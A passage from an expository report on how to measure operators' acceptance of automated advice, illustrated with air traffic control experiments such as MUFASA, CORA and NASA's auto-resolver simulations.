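- The operator accepted 120/160, or 75 per cent, of the right advice.
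- The operator rejected 20/40, or 50 per cent, of the wrong advice.
- Of the 60 rejections, 20 were justified, or one third.

The last figure, which makes the operator look unreasonably suspicious, depends heavily on how often the tool is right. If only 100 of the 200 recommendations had been right, an operator who behaved in the same way would have rejected 25 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so two thirds of the rejections would have been justified.

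A single overall score for appropriate acceptance can also mislead. This operator responded appropriately in 140 cases, while someone who accepted every recommendation would have done so in 160. But if the operator succeeds 80 per cent of the time when working alone, the earlier formula for joint success gives a success rate of 84 per cent in these cases, compared with 80 per cent for someone who accepted every recommendation.

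An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it helps to report responses to right and wrong advice separately. Adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) than without (40.0 per cent). They seem to have become slightly more willing to follow advice in general, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

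### Whether the advice changed the decision

An operator who accepts correct advice may already have reached the same answer. To separate agreement from influence, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to decide, then show them the advice and let them reconsider. They exclude cases in which the first decision matches the advice and calculate two ratios from the rest.

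Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = initially wrong decisions corrected after right advice / all initially wrong decisions that met right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = initially right decisions kept despite wrong advice / all initially right decisions that met wrong advice

These ratios can lead to a very different assessment of the operator with 200 recommendations. Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether two aircraft need any action. The operator's first answer matched 110 of the 160 right recommendations and 15 of the 40 wrong ones. All 125 matches count as acceptances, although the advice didn't change the operator's answer. The operator accepted 10 of the other 50 right recommendations, so RAIR is 20 per cent. The operator accepted 5 of the other 25 wrong ones and resisted 20, so RSR is 80 per cent.

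When the operator and the computer disagreed, the operator switched to the computer's answer 20 per cent of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Overall, the operator accepted 75 per cent of right advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice. This difference came entirely from the operator's first answers, which were right more often than not, rather than from skill at judging the advice.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs that people rely on a tool too much: they accept more advice than the tool's accuracy warrants, they accept wrong advice more often than right, or wrong advice overturns their correct answers more often than right advice corrects their mistakes. The operator in the example shows none of these signs. The operator accepts 70 per cent of the advice from a tool that is 80 per cent accurate, and accepts 50 per cent of the wrong advice but 75 per cent of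 the right. Wrong advice overturns the operator's correct answers exactly as often as right advice corrects the operator's mistakes. An operator can therefore show none of the three signs without being able to judge the advice at all.

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 199 people, recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants who received plain advice had an RAIR of 30 per cent and an RSR of 72 per cent. They therefore gave in to wrong advice 28 per cent of the time, almost as often as they accepted right advice, and mostly kept their first answer. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but someone who never changes an answer has a perfect RSR and an RAIR of zero, so neither ratio means much without the other. When the software highlighted the words behind its advice, RAIR rose to 39 per cent while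 RSR hardly changed (69 per cent), which is better evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, originally a way to analyse how well people detect faint signals, separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general readiness to accept. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases in which a person and a computer disagree. Let H be the share of right advice that the person accepts, F the share of wrong advice accepted, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

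discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. A positive c means that the person tends to reject advice, and a negative c means that they tend to accept it. Over all 200 recommendations in the example, H is 0.75 and F is 0.5, so d′ is 0.67 and c is −0.34. These values make the operator seem fairly discerning and inclined to accept advice. In the 75 cases of disagreement, however, H and F are both 0.2, so d′ is zero and c is 0.84, which shows that the operator could not tell right advice from wrong and tended to reject it.

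Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including doctors looking for skin cancer and for lesions in the colon. People and computer disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the computer's answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43, which means people had some ability to tell good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, which means they tended to keep their own answers. Since the computer was right in 77 per cent of all cases, they gave up a good deal of accuracy.

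A neutral bias is not always the best one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for how much evidence of an error a person should require before correcting a computer's work. Leaving aside any extra value from correct decisions, it amounts to

threshold = (chance advice is right / chance it is wrong) × (cost of rejecting right advice / cost of accepting wrong advice)

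Operators should reject a recommendation when what they see is at least this many times as likely with wrong advice as with right advice. If a tool is right 80 per cent of the time, the first ratio, of right advice to wrong, is 4. If accepting wrong advice does four times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the threshold is 1. If it does 40 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.1, and operators should reject even advice that looks quite likely to be right. Suspicion that seems excessive may therefore be sensible where a mistake could cause a collision.

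Good tools make few errors, so these measures are unreliable for individual operators. If a controller receives four wrong advisories in a month and rejects them all, F is zero and d′ is infinite. A standard correction adds one half to the number of wrong advisories accepted and one to the total, which makes F 0.5/5, or 0.1. This makes d′ finite, but four cases are still far too few to assess an individual controller.

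*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a similar distinction between two kinds of loss. The loss from poor discrimination is how far a real person falls short of an ideal one who accepts the same share of advice but always chooses the best cases to accept. Any further gap between that ideal person and one who can also choose how much advice to accept is the loss from accepting too much or too little. Encouraging operators to accept more advice could reduce only this second loss.

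Researchers have not agreed on a measure of acceptance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and finds that different approaches classify the same behaviour differently. If a person starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer as advice and keeps it, the traditional approach counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' approach excludes the case. Only 8 of the 22 studies reported under-reliance as a separate measure, compared with 13 for over-reliance. Twenty studies used novices, and most tasks had a fixed correct answer, so it is unclear how well the measures suit controllers or doctors.

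### Finding out what the operator would have done

Twenty of those 22 experiments asked participants to decide before they saw the advice. This is difficult in live work, where a controller may have only ten seconds to spare and having to find a solution first would defeat the tool's purpose.

Asking operators for a first decision also changes their behaviour. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide first, although they prefer and trust designs that don't require this. An experiment that asks for a first decision may therefore underestimate how readily operators accept wrong advice in normal use.

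Researchers can also withhold the advice at random and measure how often operators do what it would have recommended. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a computer recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9 per cent when the judge did not. Counting only the cases where the judge saw the recommendation would give an acceptance rate of about 76 per cent, but showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

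This design takes no extra time from the person deciding, but it shows only an average effect and cannot identify which decisions changed. It is also harder to justify where missing advice could endanger someone. Simulators avoid that risk and also let researchers record each operator's solutions in advance. Westin and colleagues had controllers solve 36 conflicts by hand, four to six weeks before the main experiment. When the same conflict came up again, most controllers varied the aircraft they moved, the direction of the turn or the separation, so an earlier solution only roughly predicts what a controller would do later.

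### Who decides which advice was right

All the measures of appropriate acceptance require someone to judge whether the advice was right. Outcomes often can't show this, because people see only the result of the action taken. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released without it. Similarly, once a controller has turned an aircraft, nobody can observe how the tool's alternative would have worked out.

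A simulation can replay the traffic with the rejected advice, but it may show that both solutions were safe. Choosing the better one then requires a view on how much extra separation is worth a longer flight. For the same conflict, the optimised program used by Westin and colleagues aimed for a separation of 6.6 nautical miles in the Italian simulation and 10.7 in the Swedish one, because the researchers had given it different options. A controller who prefers 7 miles would look sensible by the first standard. By the second, the same choice would waste neither time nor fuel but would depart from the "optimal" advice by more than 3 miles. The researchers concluded that what is optimal depends partly on the user's preferences.

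It makes more sense to judge safety separately from efficiency. A reviewer can first check whether the operator's action kept the required separation without creating another conflict, and whether the advice would have done the same. If so, the rejection was not a safety error, and the reviewer can compare the two on delay, fuel and workload. Ideally, expert reviewers should not know which solution came from the tool, because knowing could influence their verdict.

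### When acceptance becomes a target

Managers who have paid for a tool may want to set a target for its acceptance rate. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that this applies to monitoring how people oversee computers. A developer could meet the target by showing advice only for easy conflicts, copying operators' habits or counting nudges as acceptances, and an operator could do so by pressing "accept" and then giving the pilot a different instruction.

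More seriously, operators could start accepting advice that they would otherwise have rejected. They can meet an acceptance target higher than the tool's accuracy only by accepting some wrong advice. If 160 of 200 recommendations are right, a 90 per cent target requires 180 acceptances, so even an operator who could identify every wrong recommendation would have to accept 20 of them.

A high rejection rate would be an equally poor target. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends also examining reasons, review times and individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, that someone audits a sample of agreements, and that overriding the computer does not harm anyone's career.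 If only rejections required a written explanation, a busy operator would have a reason to accept advice regardless of its quality.

### What to log

Many organisations could not calculate these measures from their existing logs. To detect a rejection, an analyst has to link the recommendation to what the person did later, and *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) reports that working systems often do not record that link. In air traffic control, for example, a controller may read the advice and radio the turn to the pilot without touching the tool, and the advice would then appear as unanswered in a log of button presses.

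Outcomes also matter. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and a record of clicks alone cannot show that. A safety-critical organisation would need to log at least the following.

| What to record | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|
| An identifier for each recommendation and each conflict or case, with the software version | To count consistently and notice when the tool changes |
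| The full recommendation and the data behind it | To check later whether it was right given what the tool knew |
| When it appeared and expired, and what the system did if nobody answered | To separate silence from consent |
| The response (accepted as given, nudged, adjusted, changed, rejected or unanswered) and its time | To calculate the rate under any counting rule |
| The action actually carried out, including spoken instructions, linked to the recommendation | To measure distance and find rejections that no button recorded |
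| The operator's own plan where available, and any cases in which the organisation withheld advice at random | To estimate whether the advice changed anything |
| Workload at the time | To interpret fast acceptances and missing answers |
| Short reasons for a sample of acceptances and rejections | To find information that the tool lacked, and acceptances nobody checked |
| The outcome, and a later review of both the advice and the action | To separate justified rejections from losses |

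## Controllers offered their own earlier solutions

Operators may reject a recommendation because it is wrong, or because it is not what they would have done themselves. These two reasons are hard to separate when a tool calculates its own solutions, so Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, used controllers' solutions instead of a conflict-solving program. They recorded how air traffic controllers solved conflicts by hand, then presented the recordings as advice from a computer. Half of the advice each controller received was the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half came from colleagues.

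The experiment was part of MUFASA, a European research project that began in 2011. It tested strategic conformance, the match between a tool's way of solving problems and the operator's. Westin counts the tool's apparent reasoning as part of that match, although operators see only the solution. If a tool turns the same aircraft in the same direction as the controller would have, the controller may well assume that the tool reasoned in the same way. Westin hopes that people will be willing to use a conforming tool, but does not expect it to find better solutions than they would.

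### Four conflicts in sixteen disguises

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon area control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve worked en-route traffic, three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training, and one worked in a tower. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience, so most were early in their careers.

In the first week, each controller worked through sixteen practice scenarios and sixteen recorded ones without any advice. A scenario showed a square of airspace 50 nautical miles across, with every aircraft at the same altitude and no wind. It ran for two minutes at four times real speed, so it covered eight minutes of traffic. The controller had to send aircraft towards their exit points and keep them apart. The researchers had put one pair of aircraft on course for a conflict, and the others served partly as a distraction.

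There were only four distinct scenarios. The researchers rotated each one to make four versions and renamed the entry and exit points, so each controller solved the same conflict four times. They spent the next two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advisories. In the fourth week, the same controllers worked through the same scenarios again, now with what the researchers called an "automation advisory".

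Suppose one controller resolved a conflict in the first week by turning aircraft B right, while a colleague slowed aircraft A. In the fourth week, the first controller might see "turn B right" in one version of that scenario and "slow A" in another. The colleague's solution had to resolve the conflict, and it counted as different only if it applied to the other aircraft or used a different type of instruction or a different direction.

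The researchers told the controllers that an advisory would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. In the debriefing, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

### The display and the 15 seconds

Controllers used a prototype called the Solution Space Diagram, which shows where an aircraft can safely go. To see how it works, draw a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles around aircraft B, and then two lines from aircraft A that just touch the circle. If A's velocity relative to B points between those lines, and neither aircraft changes course or speed, the two will come closer than 5 miles. The angle between the lines is

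2 × arcsin(5/d)

where d is the distance between the aircraft in nautical miles. It is 29 degrees at 20 miles and 60 degrees at 10. Controllers give instructions in actual headings and speeds, not relative ones, so the software shifts the wedge by B's own velocity before drawing it.

At Shannon, the controllers saw a slice of this diagram, drawn as a ring around the selected aircraft that showed the headings available at its current speed. Red segments marked headings that would lead to a loss of separation within two minutes, yellow segments marked those that would do so in two to five minutes, and the rest of the ring was safe. Such displays were futuristic at the time, but *Solution space path planning* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre introduced one for resolving conflicts.

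Controllers did not accept the diagram immediately. In *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, Borst, Westin and Hilburn (2012) tested it without advisories on three retired controllers and two students. The controllers doubted its accuracy and usefulness. They also lost separation in half of their scenarios, and the students in none, but the controllers' screen had a lower resolution, which made distances harder to judge.

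An advisory appeared on the ring as an orange line for a new heading, a larger or smaller orange ring for a new speed, or both. A beep sounded, and a window opened with an "accept" button, a "reject" button and a 15-second countdown, equal to a minute of flight. Some advisories used management by consent and others used management by exception.

Controllers had only two buttons, so they could not record partial agreement. A controller who liked the advised turn but wanted 5 degrees more had to reject it, or accept it and correct it afterwards. Rejecting advice was also fairly easy, because the diagram still showed the safe headings. A controller would have more work to do after a rejection if the tool showed only its preferred answer.

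### What the controllers accepted

The controllers accepted 337 of 512 advisories, or 65.8 per cent. After each scenario, they rated their agreement on a scale from 1 to 100. The table gives these ratings in standard deviations above or below the average.

| | Accepted | Agreement | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earlier solution | 75.0% | +0.23 | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | −0.23 | 5.9 seconds |
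| Complex traffic | 74.6% | +0.16 | 5.1 seconds |
| Simple traffic | 57.0% | −0.16 | 5.7 seconds |

Controllers were more willing to accept their own earlier solutions than other solutions (p = 0.005), although they believed all the advice came from the same machine. Each controller received both kinds, so the difference cannot be due to some people being more trusting than others.

The totals do not fit the procedure that Westin describes in the thesis. Sixteen controllers with sixteen aided scenarios each, and one planted conflict per scenario, should have produced 256 advisories, of which 128 would have been the controllers' own solutions. Yet the percentages seem to be based on 512 advisories, because 56.6 and 74.6 per cent match 145 and 191 out of 256 but no whole number out of 128. Perhaps each controller went through the scenarios twice, once under consent and once under exception,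 but the thesis does not explain the difference. The thesis also gives 64 of 256 as the number of their own solutions that controllers rejected, while TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61. The main result is fairly safe from these problems, because the statistical tests compared sixteen people and did not treat hundreds of decisions as independent.

Controllers also responded one second faster to their own solutions than to their colleagues'. Part of this difference arose because they took longer to reject advice than to accept it (6.9 against 4.7 seconds) and rejected more of their colleagues' solutions. But they were quicker with their own in both cases, taking 4.4 seconds to accept and 6.0 to reject, compared with 5.0 and 7.2 for those of colleagues. They seldom let the time run out, so consent and exception hardly differed in practice. The researchers found no difference between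 the two and combined the results.

The amount of traffic mattered about as much as whose solution it was. Hilburn and colleagues suggest that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. There is some support for this in the ratings, where controllers rated colleagues' solutions well below their own in simple traffic (−0.46 against +0.15), but the gap was smaller in complex traffic (−0.01 against +0.32). This change in the gap was not statistically significant. Several controllers also said afterwards that they tended to be led by the display, and that they cut short their own assessment when busy.

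The conflicts themselves may be another reason. The two busy scenarios had 8 to 14 aircraft in the sector and the two quiet ones had 3 to 8, but each of the four also had its own planted conflict. If the conflicts in the busy scenarios happened to have one fairly obvious solution, controllers would have accepted more advice there even without time pressure.

### What the rejections cost

Every advisory at Shannon solved its conflict. This is the main strength of the design, because a controller's own solution and a colleague's both worked, but differed in how well they suited the controller. It also means that the experiment cannot show that rejecting advice made anyone less safe. The researchers measured acceptance, agreement, response time and scenario difficulty, but did not compare what happened to the aircraft after an acceptance or a rejection.

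In this case, p in the earlier formula for joint success was 1, because the advice was always right. The controllers' chance of succeeding alone, q, was probably also close to 1, since they had solved the same conflicts by hand three weeks before. Few of the 175 rejections can therefore have been disuse in any serious sense.

The controllers never received bad advice. They might have been just as willing to accept an unsafe solution if it resembled their own habits, in which case strategic conformance would increase misuse as well as reduce disuse. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform.

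### Why reject your own solution?

Most surprisingly, controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions. A general prejudice against machines could explain some of these rejections, but it cannot have been very strong, because the same controllers accepted the other three quarters while believing a machine had produced them. Some may have disliked taking advice from anyone. Others may not have understood what the display was suggesting, or may have remembered their earlier solution as poor and learned from it.

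The simplest explanation is that people do not always solve the same problem in the same way. A rough calculation shows how little inconsistency would be needed. Suppose controllers always accepted a replay that matched what they now had in mind, and otherwise treated it like a colleague's solution, accepting 56.6 per cent. If k is the share of replays that still matched, then

k + (1 − k) × 0.566 = 0.75

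and k is about 0.42. Controllers could therefore have changed their minds more than half of the time and still accepted 75 per cent of their own solutions.

Some of the replays may not have been exact, either. The 2014 account describes them as exact, but the same researchers later wrote that they had mixed exact copies with averages of a controller's four attempts. An average might not feel like the controller's own solution.

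### A human adviser and a clearer display

In 2015 Westin, Borst and Hilburn reported follow-up experiments with fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They examined whether the stated source of the advice, the display or the controllers' own inconsistency could explain the rejections at Shannon. They slowed the simulation to twice real speed and gave controllers 30 seconds to respond, under management by consent. The planted conflict was now always the same, with two aircraft crossing at right angles at equal speed and due to collide in the middle of the sector. The controllers first solved it by hand four times, among other scenarios, and the researchers based the "own" advisory on the most persistent pattern in those solutions.

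The five experienced controllers received advice that supposedly came from automation in one session and from an air traffic controller in the other. They accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, whereas at the Shannon rates they would have rejected about seven. The rejected advisory was the controller's own earlier solution, labelled as automated, but a single rejection gives almost no basis for comparison.

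Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one commented that there was "no reason to distrust" the suggestions. The timing may have encouraged acceptance. Advice appeared 20 seconds into the scenario, whereas controllers working by hand had first acted on the conflict after 53 seconds on average, so many of those receiving advice may not yet have had a plan of their own.

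When asked afterwards to compare the two sources, the controllers considered the human's solutions a little safer and more like their own, and the automation's a little riskier, although the solutions were the same. Two of the five gave neutral answers throughout. This suggests that some controllers regard machine advice differently from human advice, but any effect on their decisions was too small for this experiment to detect.

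The nine trainees used both the ring diagram from Shannon and a version that showed the triangular conflict zones across the aircraft's whole range of speeds. They said the triangles helped them understand why the system suggested a solution, but found them more cluttered than the ring. They accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each display. Neither version gave a reason for choosing one solution over another, so the experiment tested the effect of showing a fuller picture of the traffic rather than explaining the advice.

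| | Shannon | Source of advice | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 controllers, including 3 trainees | 5 experienced controllers | 9 trainees |
| Simulation speed | 4 times real speed | Twice real speed | Twice real speed |
| Time to respond | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Own solutions accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 14 of 18 (77.8%) |
| Colleagues' solutions accepted | 145 of 256 (56.6%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |

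The trainees' results are weak evidence for the effect of conformance, although Westin and colleagues regard them as a replication. The gap between 77.8 and 66.7 per cent is only two advisories and was not statistically significant. Across the two follow-ups, controllers accepted 23 of 28 of their own solutions and 22 of 28 of their colleagues'. These samples are too small to rule out an effect as large as the one at Shannon, but the results do little to confirm it.

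A change of display may have weakened the comparison. The trainees had recorded their own solutions with the ring, which makes speed changes harder to plan. With the triangles they tended to use speed more often, so they may no longer have chosen a turn they had recorded earlier. A tool that imitates an operator's habits may need retraining whenever the display changes.

### How consistent controllers are

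The fourteen controllers were more consistent in their broad approach to the crossing than in the details. Seven usually sent the aircraft they moved behind the other one, four usually sent it in front, and three did each twice. Six consistently moved the same aircraft, and seven preferred a right turn for whichever aircraft they moved, but only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Four usually moved both aircraft.

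Eleven of the fourteen controllers counted as consistent, but by a lenient standard. It required the same choice in at least three of four attempts, and a person who chose between "behind" and "in front" by tossing a coin would meet it in 10 of the 16 possible sequences. If all fourteen had chosen this way, about nine would have looked consistent. Ten controllers solved the conflict in the same way all four times by at least one of the researchers' definitions, which is more convincing, although having several definitions also made a match easier to find.

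Westin later analysed the manual solutions from all three experiments, including Shannon, and found a similar pattern. Controllers were consistent in broad strategy, such as whether to pass behind or in front and whether to move one aircraft or both, but not in details such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. They also disagreed with one another about the best solution. Experienced controllers were slightly more consistent than trainees in choosing whether to pass behind or in front.

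This makes inconsistency the most likely reason for the rejections at Shannon. The researchers matched advice to controllers by aircraft, type of instruction and direction, which are partly the details in which controllers vary most. A controller might still have wanted to send one aircraft behind the other, but rejected a replay that did so with a left turn. This evidence is indirect, and a better test would be to check whether the controllers who varied most when working by hand also rejected more of their own solutions.

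Asking controllers what they prefer may not help much. Seven of the fourteen consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B, yet none of them named this as their preferred solution in the questionnaire afterwards, and four controllers said they would rather send B behind A. Designers who build a tool from interviews could end up with strategies that controllers describe but do not use.

### Conformance as a design aim

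A personalised tool is worth building only if controllers differ from one another and each is reasonably consistent. The results suggest that it would be useful for a tool to learn whether a particular controller prefers to send one aircraft behind or in front of the other. Predicting the exact turn looks much less promising, and controllers would probably still reject many suggestions from a tool that tried to do so.

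The simulations also left out much of what makes up a controller's style. The controllers could not change an aircraft's altitude, and they worked with an unfamiliar display in imaginary airspace at two or four times real speed. Their "own" solutions were the ones they preferred under those restrictions. In a real sector, they might be more consistent because they know the routes, or less consistent because they have more options.

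Personal styles can also make teamwork harder. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic to one another, so each needs to anticipate what the other will do. Westin points out that training deliberately makes their styles more alike, and a tool that encouraged individual habits would counteract that training.

Westin and colleagues propose introducing a new tool with advice that closely matches the controller's style, then moving gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. It is unknown whether controllers would accept this shift. At Shannon they used the aid for only part of one week, and its advice never changed in style or became better than their own.

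A working tool could not simply replay a controller's old solutions, because real conflicts do not recur in rotated and renamed form. It would have to infer the controller's preferences and apply them to new traffic. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), such preferences remain extremely difficult to express mathematically, and optimised solutions often look erratic or robotic to controllers. CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, reports that when a later European project used machine learning to personalise advice, controllers often responded to it more favourably, but in some cases they preferred the optimised advice or advice based on the group.

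## Experiments with advice computed by machines

Controllers can reject solutions that a computer works out itself for reasons that never arose with replays. For example, a sound solution may arrive too late or move an aircraft that a colleague is controlling. Researchers in Europe and the United States have tested several such programs with controllers. Acceptance varied considerably, partly because of the quality of the advice and partly because of how it was presented and how much work it took to carry out.

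### CORA: three ways to present a solution

CORA, the assistant built on a library of controllers' strategies, could present its solutions in several ways. Ten controllers compared three designs in November 2002, according to *CORA COnflict Resolution Assistant* (2003), a presentation by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management agency. The controllers averaged nearly 19 years' experience, and six were still active.

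| Design | What appears on the screen | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| User-driven | The conflict; up to five solutions if the controller asks for them | The conflict remains |
| Collaborative | The conflict and a sign that solutions are ready; up to five if the controller asks to see them | The conflict remains |
| Automatic | The single best-ranked solution; details of the conflict on request | The computer carries out the solution when the time comes |

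After the day's exercises, seven controllers preferred the collaborative design and three the user-driven one. Nobody chose the automatic design, the only one that used management by exception. But the controllers' ratings of how well they and the computer had cooperated in each exercise did not differ reliably between the three designs. EUROCONTROL's possible explanations included that the preferences were politically motivated, that there was experimenter bias, and that controllers could not tell the designs apart.

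The traffic also followed a fixed script that the controllers could not alter. They judged the tool by watching it, so the vote measures their attitude toward it, and nobody could have calculated an acceptance rate.

Timing had a clearer effect. Ratings of cooperation differed reliably between warnings of 5, 10 and 15 minutes from CORA, and controllers preferred the two longer periods because they left time to plan. When controllers could choose any warning period, they chose between 7 and 20 minutes.

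### Solutions on request

In August 2012 NASA's Ames Research Center simulated four stages of automation, from ordinary control by voice to a system in which computers resolve most conflicts themselves. At the third stage, controllers could ask a program called the auto-resolver for a solution, then send, modify or cancel it. *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, by Homola, Morey and colleagues, examines six 40-minute runs at this stage.

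Five current or recently retired front-line managers from American control centres each worked one sector of simulated airspace around Cleveland. The simulated traffic was about 50 per cent heavier than real traffic at the time. Half the aircraft could receive instructions by data link, so controllers did not have to read them out over the radio.

Controllers could influence the program's search slightly. Clicking on an aircraft's altitude made the program look first for a different altitude for that aircraft, and clicking elsewhere on the label made it look for a change of route. Controllers mostly clicked on the countdown to the conflict, which indicated a preference for one of the two aircraft but not for a type of manoeuvre.

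| | Number |
|---|---|
| Conflicts displayed, counted once for each controller who saw them | 1,073 |
| Conflicts for which the controller consulted the auto-resolver | 22% |
| Requests to the auto-resolver | 354 |
| Requests for which it found no solution within its limits | 72 |
| Solutions that the researchers analysed | 258 |
| Accepted | 118 (46%) |
| Rejected | 140 (54%) |

The researchers usually counted a solution as accepted if the controller sent it to the aircraft, entered it as a route change or proposed it to a neighbouring controller, and as rejected if the controller cancelled it. If the controller cancelled a solution and then issued an identical instruction, the researchers reclassified it as accepted, whereas a simple log of button presses would have recorded a rejection. A solution that the controller altered before sending would apparently have counted as accepted too.

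Controllers accepted 46 per cent of the solutions they asked for, but they rarely asked. They accepted 118 solutions for 1,073 displayed conflicts, so computed advice settled at most about one conflict in nine. One controller consulted the auto-resolver for 6 per cent of conflicts, another for 34 per cent.

Homola and colleagues looked for features that distinguished rejected solutions from accepted ones. Three made a noticeable difference.

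| Feature of the solution | Rejected when present | Rejected when absent |
|---|---|---|
| It moved an aircraft without data link | 74% | 47% |
| It moved an aircraft under another controller | 75% | 51% |
| The aircraft would have come too close outside the controller's own sector | 67% | 45% |

All three reasons concern the work a solution involves more than its quality. Without data link, the controller has to read a new route to the pilot and then enter it in the computer. Moving another controller's aircraft requires coordination, and a conflict in the next sector can be left to the controller there. The earlier calculation of time saved was based on the assumption that computed solutions and controllers' own solutions take the same effort to carry out. In this simulation, a computed route could take more effort to carry out than an altitude the controller had thought of, so rejecting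 it could be quicker.

The researchers also reviewed what happened after each of the 140 rejections. Most often, the controller looked for a solution that moved the other aircraft. The next most common responses were to issue a different type of manoeuvre, such as a change of altitude instead of route, and to leave the conflict unresolved until the aircraft passed to another controller. Homola and colleagues suspect that controllers sometimes requested solutions to see how an aircraft's new path would fit into the traffic, without firmly intending to use them, in which case a rejected solution could still have been useful.

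The controllers' opinions support that reading. They rated their confidence in the solutions at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and all five ranked the auto-resolver first or second among the tools they had. They also kept requesting solutions at a steady rate, with about 43 displayed per run, although the researchers had expected so many rejections to discourage requests. Operators can therefore reject a tool's advice often and still think well of it, though this evidence comes from only five people.

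There is little sign that the rejections did harm. Aircraft came closer than the required minimum 15 times in the six runs, and the auto-resolver was involved in only two of those cases. In one, the warning appeared less than a minute beforehand, too late for a tool designed to work at least three minutes ahead. In the other, the auto-resolver had failed three times to find a solution. At most one of the 140 rejected solutions can therefore have belonged to a conflict in which aircraft came too close.

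### Different habits

Controllers probably rejected some recommendations because they favoured different manoeuvres from the auto-resolver. In *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues compared how conflicts were resolved in all four stages of the NASA simulation. In the first two stages, controllers worked by voice and resolved more than 80 per cent of conflicts by changing an aircraft's altitude. The auto-resolver mostly proposed route changes, and in the fourth stage, where it could act alone, it seldom used altitude changes.

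Controllers also preferred to move whichever aircraft was already climbing or descending. Mercer and colleagues suggest building this preference into the program, so that controllers would be more likely to accept its recommendations. That would be a form of strategic conformance, but the program would match controllers in general instead of one individual.

However, a program that copied controllers' habits at the second stage would soon have been out of date. Route changes made up 7 per cent of resolutions at that stage and 32 per cent at the third, when controllers could send a new route by data link. Some of the increase may consist of the auto-resolver's own solutions, but the researchers attribute much of it to the easier way of sending instructions. Controllers had preferred altitude changes partly because they needed only short radio messages.

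### Ranked solutions in a menu

The US Federal Aviation Administration tested a different arrangement, in which solutions appeared as soon as a controller began to enter an instruction. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) reports on twelve controllers who worked in pairs on simulated sectors from the Kansas City centre. In each pair, a radar controller handled the traffic and an associate helped with planning and coordination. They worked without the advice, with it on the associate's screen only, and with it on both screens. During each 50-minute run, traffic rose from light to well above the level at which supervisors would normally step in.

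Controllers opened the menus more often when the menus contained advice. Radar controllers opened them an average of 27 times per run with advice and 18 times without it, while associates opened them 33 times with advice and 21 times without it. These figures measure interest in the menus, not acceptance of the advice, since a controller could open a menu, read the ranking and choose something else.

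Opening them more often did not measurably improve efficiency. Controllers' workload ratings did not differ reliably with and without the advice, nor did the time or distance that aircraft flew. There were fewer short-term conflict alerts when the advice was available, which suggests that controllers were dealing with problems earlier. All twelve said they had not had enough training, and their workload ratings were still falling on the last day, so a longer experiment might have found a benefit.

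Hah and colleagues conclude that the controllers generally accepted the tool, by which they mean that the controllers had a favourable attitude towards it. All twelve called it useful, although some found it less useful when they were very busy, which is when designers most hope to help. On a scale from −5 to 5, controllers rated the availability of solutions at 1.83 and the number of unacceptable solutions at −1.25, though the second rating did not differ reliably from zero. Some complained of too many steps, too much information and too many false alerts. One controller said ten minutes' warning was too long to be useful and wanted two to five, whereas the controllers who tested CORA had found five minutes too short.

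### MAHALO: personal, group and optimised advice

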